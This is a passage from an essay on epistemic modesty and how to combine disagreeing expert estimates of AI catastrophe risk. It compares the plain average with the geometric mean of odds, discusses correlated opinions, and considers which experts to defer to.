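Many people reply that the experts are biased or have a poor record. Lewis asks them, "How are you better?" An amateur economist may have the same ideological biases as the professionals and know less economics. Even if you discredit one group of experts, another can take its place, such as intelligent outsiders who have thought hard about the topic. Lewis advises people who believe they have evidence the experts lack to publish it. If the experts hardly change their minds, the evidence was probably weaker than it seemed. The 2023 project was roughly such a test in both directions, and by Lewis's standard each group should have concluded that its arguments were less compelling than it had thought.

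Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked this kind of modesty in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, arguing that how much we should trust experts depends on their incentives. It is hard to beat the stock market because anyone who spots a wrong price can make money by correcting it. A central bank can persist in a bad policy because its officials have no such reward for fixing it. Yudkowsky was confident that the Bank of Japan was doing this, and sided with economists who criticised it on their blogs. *Book review* (2017), a blogger's account of the book, places its position between excessive respect for prestigious institutions and the cynicism of most outsiders. In *Hero Licensing* (2017), a supplement to the book, Yudkowsky offers his own work on AI as a case study.

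The argument has some force for AI risk. Nobody gets rich by giving an accurate p(doom), so there is no reason to expect the average opinion of AI researchers to be as hard to improve on as a stock price. But the same applies to the opinions of safety researchers, including Yudkowsky. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, a chapter of the book, he warns that if you think sloppily, you will "detect inadequacy every time you go looking for it".

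Even if Yudkowsky's argument is a reason to trust a consensus less, Lewis asks whether you have any reason to trust yourself more. Lewis also recommends little confidence in any answer when the experts disagree, as they do on AI risk. That advice counts against Yudkowsky's 95% and LeCun's 0.01%, but it helps little in choosing between 2% and 20%.

Lewis's position and the equal-weight view both have an awkward consequence. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, notes that people who hold the equal-weight view should become less confident in it, because not everyone believes it. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty distillation* asks what a modest person should do if the experts on reasoning reject modesty. This is a problem for anyone certain of the rule, but it hardly justifies ignoring other people's views. Even someone who gives the rule only a 50%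 chance of being right has a reason to move part of the way toward them.

A person can also keep her own credence but defer to others in how she acts. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any member can launch a project alone. If the project's net harm equals the typical error in each member's estimate of its value, each member has a 16% chance of mistakenly approving it, and in a group of four the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. A developer who puts AI risk at 0.1% could therefore treat other people's estimate of 20% as a reason not to release a system alone. The same reasoning applies to someone who could block a beneficial project alone.

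### Where is the middle?

Even people who want to compromise need a rule for finding the middle. The two groups could meet at about 10%, the plain average, or at 1.7% if each moves by the same number of doublings. The second rule takes the geometric mean of the odds, which is the square root of their product:

√(1/832 × 1/4) ≈ 1/58

Philosophers' examples tend to hide this problem because they use numbers near 50%. For Adam's 80% and Beatrice's 40%, the first rule gives 60% and the second 62%. Near zero the rules behave very differently:

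| Estimates to combine | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% and 20% | 10% | 1.7% |
| One in a billion and 20% | 10% | 0.0016% |
| 0% and 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.12% and 20%, combined before new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 | 53% | 15% |
| 0.12% and 20%, combined after the same evidence | 36% | 15% |

The plain average makes sense if you think one of two people has the right probability but can't tell which. Lewis defends it for peers by arguing that an outsider who used it on many such pairs would make the smallest expected error. Its weakness is that lowering one estimate from 0.12% to one in a billion barely changes the average, so the higher estimate largely determines the result.

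The geometric mean makes sense if both people weigh the same considerations and each is about as likely to make the odds several times too high as several times too low. It also gives the same answer whether people combine their estimates before or after they see new evidence, as the last two rows show. Its weakness is that one person's estimate of 0% can make the combined estimate 0%, whatever the others believe.

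A defender of the plain average can explain the difference between 53% and 36%. The new evidence was about 2.8 times as probable on the concerned group's view as on the skeptics', so the weights we give the two views should shift from 50:50 to about 73:27. Averaging with the new weights also gives 53% after the evidence. A Bayesian can therefore start with the plain average, but she has to stop weighting the two sides equally as soon as one of them predicts events better.

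The better rule for AI risk depends on why the groups differ. The average is better if one group's whole picture of AI is wrong, while the geometric mean is better if both have roughly the right picture but misjudge the strength of the evidence. The two sides could accept everything Lewis says about modesty and still disagree about which rule to use, and their answers would then differ sixfold.

### What does somebody else's number tell you?

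Both rules may be wrong for a Bayesian, who would use the other person's number to work out how strong her evidence is, as Ann and Ben did. If your neighbour says his house has a 60% chance of burning down this year, you can infer that he knows something alarming, because you know roughly how often houses burn down. People don't share a starting point like this for AI.

Suppose a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.12% hears that a stranger puts it at 20%. He trusts her reading of the evidence and hasn't seen any of it himself. If she started at 1%, her evidence has a likelihood ratio of about 25, and he should go up to about 3%. If she started at 20%, her evidence was neutral and he should stay where he is. If she started at 50%, her evidence was reassuring and he should go down to 0.03%. Since he doesn't know where she started, he would learn more by asking which observations changed her mind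 and by how much.

### When many people repeat one opinion

A large number of people who agree should be more persuasive than one. Lewis compares them to repeated readings from a poor thermometer. The average of 100 independent readings has a typical error ten times smaller than a single reading. But people who argue about AI read the same essays and each other's forecasts. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of *r*, then *n* people are worth only

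n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred people are worth about two.

Kelly gives an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly all people of his generation who had studied at Oxford accepted a certain distinction between kinds of truth, while most who had studied at Harvard rejected it. Kelly argues that a student's belief adds nothing to the evidence if she holds it only because her teacher does. He doesn't claim that students are wrong to believe their teachers, who may be better judges.

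Suppose a skeptic puts the risk at 0.12% and treats each informed person's worry as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. Ten people who became worried independently would raise his estimate to 55%. If nine of them copied the first, it should rise only to 0.24%. A concerned person should likewise discount agreement among calm superforecasters if those forecasters learned the same habits and read each other's comments.

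Modesty can make this worse. A comment under *In defence of epistemic modesty* describes unpublished simulations in which people guess a cow's weight one after another, each combining her own observation with the average of earlier guesses. In these simulations, the more people defer, the more slowly the crowd's average approaches the true weight. The arithmetic supports this. If each person gives 90% weight to the earlier average, the first guess still makes up about two thirds of the crowd's average after a hundred people.

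*In defence of epistemic modesty* suggests keeping two numbers as a remedy. Adam can put the probability that the tree is an oak at 80% "by my lights" and at 60% once he takes Beatrice's view into account. He should usually publish the first, so that others can combine it with their own without counting Beatrice twice. Lists of p(doom)s don't distinguish the two, so we can't tell how many of the people on them have already averaged in the others' estimates.

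### Whom should you defer to?

AI researchers understand the systems, but most have no special training in forecasting. Superforecasters have proven records, though only on short-range questions, and safety specialists know the arguments best. Their medians were 10% in the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, 0.38% for superforecasters in 2022 and 25% for safety leaders in February 2026. The superforecasters' figure covers only extinction by 2100, so the three aren't strictly comparable, but they show how much depends on the choice:

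| Groups given equal weight | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 12% | 5% |
| Researchers and safety leaders | 18% | 16% |
| Researchers and superforecasters | 5% | 2% |

To decide which experts to defer to, a person has to judge whether AI catastrophe is more like an engineering problem, a forecasting question or a subject that needs its own specialists. The skeptics and the concerned group already disagree about this because they differ in how much they trust theoretical arguments. Each side can therefore sincerely defer to the experts it considers best qualified and still end up close to its original view.

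### Which reasons for not deferring are fair?

People on either side can justifiably give an estimate less weight because its author answered a different question, didn't state her prior or copied the number from someone else. These reasons apply just as much to estimates from allies. A skeptic who treats the estimates of worried people as a single piece of evidence because those people all know each other should also ask how independent the estimates that reassure him are.

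Private evidence is also a fair reason to give one's own view more weight than an opponent's, but only until the evidence is public and competent opponents have considered it. A better forecasting record is another, to the extent that it covers similar questions. At present, neither side has a much better record.

Special pleading means applying a doubt only to one's opponents. Concerned people do this if they dismiss optimists at AI companies because of their salaries but ignore the careers on their own side that depend on the danger being real. Skeptics do it if they attribute other people's worry to temperament but treat their own calm as a response to the facts. People on either side do it if they count experts as serious only when those experts agree with them, then cite that agreement as support.

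"They don't understand the arguments" is harder to classify. It is a fair reason to discount the view of someone who has never heard of instrumental convergence, and Field's survey suggests that many AI researchers haven't. But it was a poor reason in the 2023 project, where the skeptics could state the case for concern accurately. A concerned participant could still insist that the skeptics didn't see how strong the case was, and a skeptic could insist that the concerned group had been persuaded by a clever story. One of them might be right, but neither could expect an outsider to accept the claim before judging the arguments.
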